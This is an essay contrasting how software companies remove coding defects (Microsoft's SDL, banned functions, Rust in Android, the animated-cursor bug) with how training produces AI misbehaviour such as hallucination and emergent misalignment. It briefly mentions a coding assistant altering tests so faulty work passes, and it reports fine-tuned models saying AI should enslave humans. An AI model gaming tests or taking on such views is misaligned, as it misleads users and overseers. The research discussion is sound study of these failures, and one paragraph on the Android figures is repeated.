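# Why learned AI misbehaviour cannot be engineered out like coding defects

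## Coding defects and how the secure development lifecycle removes them

A coding defect is an error in a program's source code, and security engineers call it a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. Learned misbehaviour is unwanted conduct that results from an AI model's training, not from an instruction someone wrote. For instance, a chatbot may agree with whatever its user believes, or a coding assistant may alter the tests so that its faulty work passes them. A common argument in AI safety holds that developers cannot engineer learned misbehaviour out of a model as software companies do with coding defects. An engineer can find the lines that contain a coding defect, rewrite them, and often forbid the construct that led to the mistake. Learned misbehaviour comes from data and rewards, so there is no faulty line to find.

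A program is a list of instructions in a programming language, which a computer carries out exactly. A trained model also runs as a program, but that program is short and does little except arithmetic. What the model does with an input depends almost entirely on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts. Language models are trained in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. During post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and on rewards, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of merely continuing a passage. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, the developers' scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.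 Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the file that stores them has no comments explaining them.

Another assumption in the argument is that engineers do remove coding defects from ordinary software. Microsoft and Google have both published a good deal about their methods and progress. Microsoft has also described, in some detail, a case in which nearly every safeguard it had put in place failed.

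### One defect from start to finish

Here is a function in C, the language of much operating-system code, that greets a user by name:

```c
#define SIZE 16

void greet(const char *name)
{
    char buf[SIZE];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function sets aside a 16-byte block of memory, called a buffer, and calls `strcpy` to copy the name into it. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, and `strcpy` copies until it reaches that byte, regardless of the buffer's size. A 19-letter name takes up 20 bytes including the zero byte, so the last four are written past the end of the buffer, an error called a buffer overrun.

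Compilers usually place a function's local variables on the stack. This region of memory also holds the function's return address, which is where the processor jumps when the function ends. If a name overruns the space reserved for it by four bytes, the extra bytes may corrupt a neighbouring variable, crash the program, or have no visible effect for years. An attacker who controls the name can supply a longer one, with the right bytes in the right position, that replaces the return address and makes the processor run the attacker's code.

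Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code for faults without running it, can catch the line in two ways. The cruder way is to search for the function's name. Microsoft's *Banned API Usage*, the documentation for one such warning, uses almost the same function as its example, with a 100-byte buffer, and explains that `strcpy` does not check whether the destination is large enough. A finer analyser tries to work out the sizes, which is harder because C does not tie a buffer to its length. In the talk *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, Lambert (2006), the manager of Microsoft's internal security group, explained how the company got round this: programmers annotated their functions to show the tool which argument gave the length of which buffer. In his example, the code sets aside 200 characters of two bytes each, then passes the number 210 to a function that fills the buffer.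 The tool identifies the line and the buffer, and reports that the writable size is 400 bytes but the function might write 420. For the greeting function and the 20-byte name, the corresponding numbers would be 16 and 20.

The fix that first comes to mind is `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length and would stop after 16 bytes. With a 20-byte name it fills the buffer and leaves no zero at the end, so the `printf` that follows reads on past the buffer until it happens upon a zero somewhere else. Howard (2011), in *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls*, listed `strncpy` among the functions Microsoft's programmers may not use, partly for this reason and partly because it returns no error when the text does not fit. Michael Howard was for years the public voice of Microsoft's secure development work. The replacement he recommended looks like this:

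```c
HRESULT greet(const char *name)
{
    char buf[SIZE];
    HRESULT hr = StringCchCopyA(buf, _countof(buf), name);
    if (FAILED(hr)) return hr;
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
    return S_OK;
}
```

The new call receives the size of the buffer, which `_countof` computes from the declaration. If the name is too long, the call copies what fits, adds a terminating zero and returns an error code, and `greet` then stops.

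The engineer then writes a regression test, a check that the team reruns after every later change to catch the old fault if it returns. Here it would confirm that `greet` gives the error for 19 letters and succeeds for 15 (16 bytes with the zero, an exact fit). The repaired program follows the same path every time it gets the same input, so one pass is enough for that input until somebody edits the code.

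All this repairs only one function, so Microsoft banned `strcpy` to deal with every other call to it in the company. Microsoft (2012) described `banned.h`, a header file that programmers include in a project to make the build report an error wherever the code calls a banned function. Howard's target was zero banned calls in new code and a falling number in old code. Microsoft (2009), announcing an addition to the list of banned functions, explained that the company could only ban a function that had demonstrably caused vulnerabilities and had a workable alternative. Howard warned that programmers can still misuse the replacements, most often by giving the wrong buffer size. For example, writing 32 in place of `_countof(buf)` in the greeting function would bring back the overrun.

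### Closing a class by design: SQL injection

SQL injection has a cleaner remedy. Suppose a web shop looks up a customer by a name from a form. Its program builds the command for the database, in the SQL language, by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

For a customer called Smith this works. But if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x closes the name early and the rest of the entry becomes part of the command. The database now looks for records where the name is x or 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, it returns the whole table. Other entries can change or delete records.

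Programmers can try to filter out dangerous characters, and they will be safe until somebody forgets one form or one character. The parameterised query removes the need for a filter:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
run(query, name)
```

The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure without using the name, so nothing in the name can alter that structure. If a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none. A programmer who uses placeholders everywhere does not have to anticipate any attacker's input. The remaining problems are code that still joins text, which a reviewer or an analyser can search for much like `strcpy`, and a few cases such as table and column names, where placeholders don't work and the programmer has to choose from a fixed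 list.

The remedy depends on the database keeping commands separate from data. Language models take in both as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model wrongly follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction.

### The lifecycle

Fixes, tests and bans deal with defects that somebody has already noticed. Microsoft wanted a routine that would find defects across thousands of engineers' work before customers did. In 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all employees a memo on "trustworthy computing", and product teams began "security pushes" in which whole groups stopped other work to review code. The company then extended this security work to the whole development process and named the result the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) divides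 the SDL into six phases.

In the requirements phase, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, called the "security buddy", who stays with the product until release and tells the team early which requirements it must meet. In the design phase, the team decides which components the product's security depends on, records the attack surface (the parts that outsiders can reach), and turns off by default any features most customers will not use. In threat modelling, which is also part of this phase, the team lists what needs protecting in each component, how someone could reach it, what harm could follow and what the team will do about it. The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process, although bug counts understate its contribution because they leave out the defects that a good threat model prevents.

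The greeting function would be reviewed in the implementation phase. Coding standards steer the programmer towards safer string handling, and Microsoft's two main static analysers, PREfix and PREfast, scan the code. Colleagues also read it, because the tools do not find everything. The team then fuzzes the program, feeding it many deliberately malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Lambert reported that by the second beta of Windows Vista, Microsoft's general-purpose fuzzer had made over 83 million manipulations of input files. For JPG images, the team first cut 19,154 sample files down to 47 that exercised the same parts of the code.

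During verification, while outside users try the beta version, the team reviews the finished code again, including code carried over from earlier versions. In the release phase, the central team, which is independent of the developers, conducts the Final Security Review to judge whether the software is ready to ship. For a major version, the review includes penetration testing, where skilled testers attack the product as an intruder would. Lipner and Howard regarded this testing more as a gauge of readiness than as a way to find bugs. In the support phase, after release, the company takes in vulnerability reports, issues updates, and holds a post-mortem on each flaw to decide whether to change a tool, a rule or the training of its engineers.

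Lipner and Howard found that new graduates, even those who had taken security courses, were more likely to have learned about cryptographic algorithms than buffer overruns. Training was therefore important, and Microsoft made yearly security education compulsory for engineers whose products the SDL covered.

Lambert's talk gave an example of the post-mortem at work. After a worm called Zotob spread through a flaw in Windows, Microsoft's engineers improved PREfast and made one of its warnings open a bug report automatically. In November 2005 the warning fired on a line in Internet Explorer 7, where a function could write a file path of unlimited length into a buffer of 260 characters. The line was still there in the second beta, and on 31 January 2006 an outsider published the overrun. Microsoft's own fuzzing found the crash eight days later. Lambert counted the episode as a success for the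 SDL, arguing that the bug was on file and the team would have fixed it before the final release. That is partly fair, but the exact report gave no protection for two months because nobody had acted on it.

### What it achieved

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through large parts of the SDL. In an interview that Microsoft (2005) published, Howard said it had 63 percent fewer vulnerabilities in its first year on the market than Windows 2000 had in its first year, counting only those rated critical or important, the top two grades on Microsoft's severity scale. Writing about the same two products earlier that year, Lipner and Howard were more cautious, calling it premature to make conclusive claims and noting that the samples were small and the periods short.

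There are other reasons to treat the 63 percent as a rough figure. Lipner and Howard report that the first Final Security Review had a significant effect on which features Windows Server 2003 left switched off, so part of the gain may come from a smaller attack surface rather than cleaner code. Microsoft also had to grade the flaws in Windows 2000 after the fact, because its severity scale did not exist when that product came out. Counts of reported flaws also depend on how hard people look. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, Howard (2008) listed the jeers such counts attracted and conceded that measuring security is a real challenge, but maintained that vulnerability counts were the only concrete measure anyone had. By that measure, Vista was on course for about half as many vulnerabilities as Windows XP Service Pack 2, despite being larger.

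The work behind the Vista figure included banning more than 120 functions and producing more than 1,400 threat models, according to Howard's 2007 slides, which the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) keeps on its site. Howard writes in *Lessons learned from the Animated Cursor Security Bug* that Microsoft's engineers replaced well over 140,000 calls with safer ones while enforcing the bans. Engineers can make such changes to source code because each call has a file name and a line number.

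Google went further and changed the language, choosing Rust for new low-level code in its Android phone system. The compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that would misuse memory, and a check while the program runs stops it if it tries to reach past the end of a buffer. The greeting function, written in ordinary Rust, would have no overrun. Security engineers call such faults memory-safety vulnerabilities, and C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid them. Google reported in September 2024 that these flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

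Google reports that the absolute number has fallen as well as the share, apart from a slight rise in 2023, even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay as people find and fix them. If the average vulnerability survives for λ years, code that is t years old retains a fraction of about e^(−t/λ) of its original vulnerabilities. Google set λ at 2.5 years in its simulation, so five-year-old code has e^(−2), or roughly one seventh, of the vulnerability density of new code. This agrees with the factor of 7.4 that Google gives for Android and its Chromium browser project. (Lifetimes from an academic study of open-source software give a smaller factor, 3.4.) If the mathematics is right, a company can reduce its stock of flaws by no longer adding unsafe code, without rewriting its old code.

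Vander Stoep also compared the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with the company's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust estimate is fragile because it rests on a single case, and people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. But even if ten more such flaws lay undiscovered in the Rust code, its density would be 2.2 per million, and the C and C++ figure would still be more than 400 times as high.

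The one near miss occurred in unsafe code in an image-decoding library. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in blocks that programmers have marked "unsafe", where some of the compiler's guarantees do not apply. Programmers need these blocks to communicate with hardware and to call older C code, and Vander Stoep was clear that banning them would not work. The marking shows reviewers where to look.

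Microsoft and Google each counted the flaws in their own products, and each had a strategy to defend. Howard closed his 2008 article with a financial company that chose Microsoft over a rival because of the SDL. I would put more weight on the Android numbers than on the 63 percent, because they cover six years and show a steady trend in the direction expected from a known mechanism.

The Android numbers deserve more weight than the 63 percent figure because they cover six years and changed in the direction a known mechanism predicts.

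### The animated-cursor bug

In late March 2007, a few months after Vista went on sale, attackers were exploiting a flaw in how Windows draws animated cursors, the small moving pictures that can replace the mouse pointer. The flaw affected every version from Windows 2000 to Vista, and Microsoft issued an update outside its normal schedule. Virus Bulletin's *ANI-hilate this week* (2007) described the mechanism. A cursor file contains a header block, marked "anih", which is always 36 bytes long. The file also states the block's length, and Windows used that number without checking it when copying the block into a fixed buffer on the stack. This is the same defect as in the greeting function, except that the attacker supplies a false length instead of a long name.

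Researchers had found the same vulnerability in the same function in 2004. NIST's *CVE-2007-0038 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the 2007 flaw as a variant of the earlier one, triggered by the second or any later "anih" block in the file. This suggests that the earlier repair covered only the first block.

Howard analysed the failure layer by layer on a Microsoft blog, and Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* reported his findings. The table follows his account.

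| Defence | How it should have helped | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ban list | Forbids copying functions that invite overruns | The code used `memcpy`, which was not on the list |
| Static analysis | Flags the faulty line | The tools gave this construct a very low priority |
| Fuzzing | Crashes the program before an attacker does | No test file contained a second "anih" block |
| Stack cookie, a secret value that the program checks before a function returns | Detects an overwritten return address | The compiler's rules saw no buffer that needed one, so it added none |
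| Address randomisation | Makes attackers guess where code sits in memory | The program caught the error after a wrong guess, so the attacker could guess again |

Lambert's 2006 statement that an attacker's first guess would fail 99.6 percent of the time bears on the last row. It means that about one guess in 250 succeeds. Those are poor odds for the attacker if a wrong guess crashes the program, but if the program keeps running, the attacker can keep guessing until one succeeds.

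Unlike `strcpy`, `memcpy` takes a length, and it goes wrong only when that length is wrong. C programs constantly call it with correct lengths, and Howard said that nobody, at Microsoft or elsewhere, had found a way to flag the dangerous calls without a great many false alarms. Microsoft changed its fuzzing tools to duplicate parts of a file and began to reconsider the compiler's rules for cookies. The ban took longer. In May 2009 Microsoft announced that `memcpy` would join its list of banned functions later that year, and Howard's list of June 2011 includes it, with a replacement that requires the size of the destination.

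Jonathan Bitle of the security firm Qualys drew a harsher lesson, telling Computerworld that old code would be the SDL's Achilles' heel, since the cursor code dated from Windows 2000 and predated the process. His view is compatible with Google's decay curve, which shows that old code has fewer vulnerabilities per line on average, because some of those that remain are ones that every earlier search missed. The cursor function had already had one security fix.

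In *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, Adrian Stone (2007), who managed the case at Microsoft's response centre, called it fair to ask why the SDL had not caught the flaw. He answered that having a planned response to flaws is itself part of the SDL. This is consistent with what Microsoft engineers Lipner and Howard had written two years before the bug. They said that current practice could not deliver software free of vulnerabilities, and gave reasons to think that no future practice would. Even perfect code, they argued, would face attacks that nobody had yet invented. Under their principle of "secure by default", developers therefore assume that flaws remain and leave as little as possible running, with as few privileges as possible.

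### What no analyser can do

The false alarms Howard complained about have a partly mathematical explanation. In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Rice's theorem rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

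For overruns the argument goes like this. Suppose someone had an analyser that always answered correctly whether a program ever writes past the end of a buffer. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q that does two things. Q runs P on x inside an emulator that checks every memory access, so that P cannot cause an overrun of its own, and if P finishes, Q deliberately writes one byte too many. Q overruns a buffer exactly when P halts on x. The analyser's answer about Q would therefore settle whether P halts, for any P and x, and Turing showed that nothing can do that. So the perfect analyser does not exist. (Strictly, an overrun is a fact about how a program runs and not about the function it computes, so Rice's theorem does not cover it word for word, but the same reduction does the job. A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle,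 but with far too many states for anyone to check.)

The theorem still allows engineers to build analysers that are right about most programs they meet, but the designers of every practical tool have to choose which kind of error it will make. PREfast and similar tools miss some real overruns in order to keep false alarms bearable. Rust's compiler instead rejects any ordinary program that it cannot establish to be safe, including some harmless ones, and leaves what it cannot settle in advance to run-time checks. Programmers have to rewrite the harmless code it rejects, but in exchange the guarantee also covers programs that nobody has written yet.

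### AI models as defect finders

By 2026, AI models had become a main source of vulnerability reports. The experience of curl, a widely used open-source tool and code library for transferring data, is unusually well recorded because its maintainers publish their verdicts. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a batch of findings from a service that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs for open-source projects. The first message reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the scanner wrongly classified most of them as security flaws.

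The same scanner led to a much more serious discovery. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a use-after-free, a fault in which a program keeps using memory it has released. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a pointer to released memory, fill that memory with its own data, and eventually make curl run the attacker's code. The maintainers thought a successful attack unlikely because it required such particular conditions, but they gave the flaw their second-highest severity grade and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The report included a complete environment in which anyone could watch the attack happen. Such reproducers used to be the hard part of a reporter's work, and the maintainers turn them into test cases for the fix.

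Finding defects has thus become easy, and there are now too few people to repair them. The curl maintainers said they were overloaded, and took a break from vulnerability reports for all of July. From late October they handled all minor flaws in public, hoping that others would share the work. They also noticed that each time they announced a fix, researchers with AI tools immediately searched for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fix. Because of these searches, cases like the animated cursor, where the same function needed a second repair three years later, may become rarer, though attackers can run the same searches.

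None of this has persuaded the maintainers to give up C. They accept that a memory-safe language could probably have prevented the September flaw, but point out that curl is almost thirty years old, that it runs on more platforms than Rust does, and that a rewrite would introduce new mistakes. Instead they are replacing the internal pointers that made this kind of error possible with identifiers that the program looks up each time it needs them.

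## How training produces misbehaviour that nobody wrote

Curl's maintainers fixed the flaw of September 2026 by changing lines of C, but a language model can misbehave even when its training code has no errors.

### The training objective

Training searches for the weights that give the smallest average error over a set of examples:

```
θ* = argmin_θ  (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )        summing over i = 1, …, N
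```

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights and N for the number of examples. Example i pairs an input x_i with the output y_i that counts as correct for it. Given x_i, the model with weights θ produces f_θ(x_i). The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y_i. The term "argmin" means "the value of θ that makes what follows smallest", and θ* is that value.

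In pretraining, x_i is a stretch of text and y_i is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. For the phrase "to be or not to …", used in an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a model that gives "be" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Pretraining looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over examples, while reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward for each answer and looks for the weights with the highest average reward.

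No computer can try every possible θ. The training program starts from random weights and takes a great many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, works out how the loss on them would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version of the method, a single weight w has this value after T steps:

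```
w_T = w_0 − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)
```

The starting value w_0 is random, η is a small constant that sets the size of the steps, and g_t is the slope of the loss with respect to w, averaged over the batch at step t. The final value is therefore a sum to which almost every example has contributed. Each slope also depends on the values of all the other weights at that moment, which earlier examples had already shaped, so removing one early example would change every later term. Nobody can say who wrote a weight and why, as an engineer could for line 6 of the greeting function.

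### What the objective leaves open

The only inputs in the formula are x_1 to x_N. How the model behaves on any other input depends on how the behaviour it learned from the examples carries over, which researchers call generalisation. The examples can leave many possibilities open, even for a very small model that takes two numbers, a and b, and computes w₁·a + w₂·b. If a and b are equal in every training example and the right answer is their common value, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the examples perfectly.

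| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Loss on the examples | Output for a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (10, −9) | 0 | 10 |

The row the training program returns depends on where it started. Testing the model on fresh examples won't reveal the difference if a and b are equal in those too.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the same thing happens in models built for practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the kind used in training. In one experiment they trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the classifiers were right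 75.9 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model, pretrained on far more images, averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated photographs, but its standard deviation was still eight times as large as on the ordinary ones.

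The team found similar effects in medicine and language. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Their accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Some extra spread was to be expected because the new camera's set was smaller, with 287 pictures against 3,712, but the team estimated that chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. They also made 100 versions of the language model BERT that judged the similarity of sentences almost equally well, with correlations with human judges between 0.87 and 0.90. The correlation between the versions' associations of professions with gender and American employment statistics was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others.

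D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a better-known problem, in which models learn a shortcut from the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were correlated with cancer in the training pictures, so any model that fitted those pictures well would have used them. If all failures were like this, identically trained models would have the same faults, but the 50 classifiers failed in different ways despite having the same data, code and objective.

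### A fault needs something to deviate from

An engineer who calls something a defect is comparing the program with what it should do. The regression test specifies part of what the greeting function should do. Some requirements don't need writing down for each program. No C program should write past the end of a buffer, for example, so a static analyser can search for overruns without any information about the program's purpose.

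A model's training objective is the only exact statement of what the model should do, and a model can score very well on it while behaving in ways its developers dislike. *Desired behaviors*, an article on how machine learning came to have an ethics of its own, quotes a well-known explanation by Ouyang and colleagues that predicting the next token on a web page "is different from the objective 'follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely'". Developers want the second objective, but nobody has a formula for it.

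Developers write down what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies use these texts in training, for instance to decide which answers deserve a high score, so the texts influence the weights. But no clause corresponds to a particular group of weights, and a reviewer cannot compare the passage on honesty with the part of the model that carries it out, as a programmer can compare a function with its description. Many clauses also depend on words like "harmful", which take judgement to apply to a new case.

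Developers can still test a written norm. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating each requirement as an explicit "contract" and then trying to break it with "stress tests", inputs designed to expose a violation. A model that fails one test has broken the contract, but if it passes them all, the testers know only how it behaves on the inputs they tried. Someone reading the repaired greeting function, by contrast, can see from the code that the copy stays within 16 bytes for any name.

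### Errors that follow from statistics

Some misbehaviour would appear even if the data contained no mistakes and the training went exactly as planned. For example, language models often state falsehoods with confidence, which is called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a widely used model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

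Their explanation begins with a set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements. A base model, one that has been through pretraining only, assigns a probability to each statement, and "err" is the total probability it gives to errors, or how often it would produce one. Next they imagine a true-or-false exam. Half of its items are valid statements drawn with the frequencies of the training text, and half are errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can be turned into an examinee by a simple rule: mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Calling the share of wrong marks err_iiv (for "is it valid"), they prove that:

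```
err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that the rule marks as valid and the total frequency of those statements in the training text.

The examinee can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of errors accepted is at most the total probability the model gives to those errors. The rejected valid statements have a total frequency in the training text that is within δ of the probability the model gives to everything the examinee rejects. That probability includes both rejected errors and rejected valid statements, and the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Each kind of failure covers half the exam, so the two failure rates add up to 2·err_iiv. The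 probabilities the model gives to accepted and rejected errors add up to err, so 2·err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

The two subtracted terms in the bound are often small. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if a model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling them down would reduce the loss, and training would already have moved in that direction. The bound therefore applies best to models that training has fitted well. A model that never erred would need a large δ, meaning it had departed from its training objective.

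Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones that occurred in its data. To estimate how many did not, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about one birthday in five that the model has to produce will belong to someone it has never met in the data. There it can do little better than pick a date. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20 percent, including one that shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows:

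```
err ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ
```

With 100 million examples and δ near zero, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, so the model would get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With one million examples, they total more than 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8 percent. The round figure of 20 percent is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

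*Innovation* (2026), a later study of the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, points out that the framework defines a fact as any statement the source of the training text could contain. In that sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to make models err more.

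"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training could make a language model more cautious in this way, but the paper argues that it often encourages guessing instead. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

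People wrote the scoring rule and can rewrite it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q then scores q − (1−q)·t/(1−t) points on average by answering, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 90 percent chance of being right.

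### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Hallucination is an error one might expect from a program that imitates text. In early 2025, researchers came across a stranger one while fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests, as one would expect.

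The model also gave disturbing answers to harmless questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It said that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, a second model that the researchers used as a judge rated 20 percent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1 as the starting model, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

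Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. The first used the same kind of requests with secure code in the answers. The second used a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The third kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of them produced similar misalignment. In their post on *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report ten training runs for the insecure models and six for each comparison, so one unlucky seed cannot explain the difference. The third comparison is the most informative because it used the same insecure code in its answers. The researchers suggest that the model picked up on the apparent intent behind the answers, since giving someone vulnerable code without warning is malicious, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is not.

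The effect also appeared in a base model that had been through no post-training, so it is not a side effect of how companies teach their models to behave. It can also arise from training data that contains no code. The researchers instructed one model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the sequences without the instruction. The numbers often had unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The second model also became misaligned, most of all when the questions had the same layout as the training data.

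*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics. All eight sets caused more misalignment than insecure code, though the team attributes this to the way it generated the advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Betley and colleagues report that, in the same work, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure, which is consistent with weights being sums over many examples.

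Emergent misalignment raises the question of underspecification in a new form. At least two kinds of model fit the 6,000 examples, one that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged and one that behaves badly in general. The objective does not favour either, but according to Soligo and colleagues, training finds the general kind more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of one such fine-tuning, hoping to find a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better, and found no strong case of one. Training here seems to lean consistently towards a result that nobody wanted, whereas the 50 image classifiers varied in many directions.

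Researchers still dispute why fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated contexts. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in GPT-4o that fine-tuning had strengthened, and found one they call a "toxic persona". On this account, insecure code strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned, and the character then appears in other contexts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this and argue that bad behaviour spreads to inputs resembling the training data. A model represents each input internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Before any fine-tuning, they used these to calculate how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average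 rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. In the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its topic. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and insecure code as advice. The code versions led to about half as much misalignment on average. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave more harmful answers on average, but those answers had no consistent relation to distance.

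The correlation is impressive, but the study has limitations. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Both choices tend to make the correlation look stronger. Their automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.6), and they did not test reinforcement learning. The comparison with instructed models shows that fine-tuning does something other than activate a general villain persona, but it does not rule out a role for Wang's persona pattern. Zhang and colleagues support the central finding, as they also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict which questions would go wrong afterwards.

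Later work has also qualified the third comparison, in which the user asked for insecure code, by finding misbehaviour that the eight questions missed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models from that comparison still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones. They also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the conversation opened with the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, reports a similar result for GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code together with an instruction to be malicious. These models misbehaved under several harmless instructions that had no such effect on the original model.

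### Are these just bugs in the data?

Several writers conclude that such faults are fundamentally different from bugs. In *AI Is Not Software*, Manheim first contrasts instructions that people write with numbers that an algorithm has "grown" from data. He argues that a model has no list of requested features to compare it with. When it does something unwanted, developers rarely go back to the training data, its closest equivalent to source code. They usually add more training or change its instructions.

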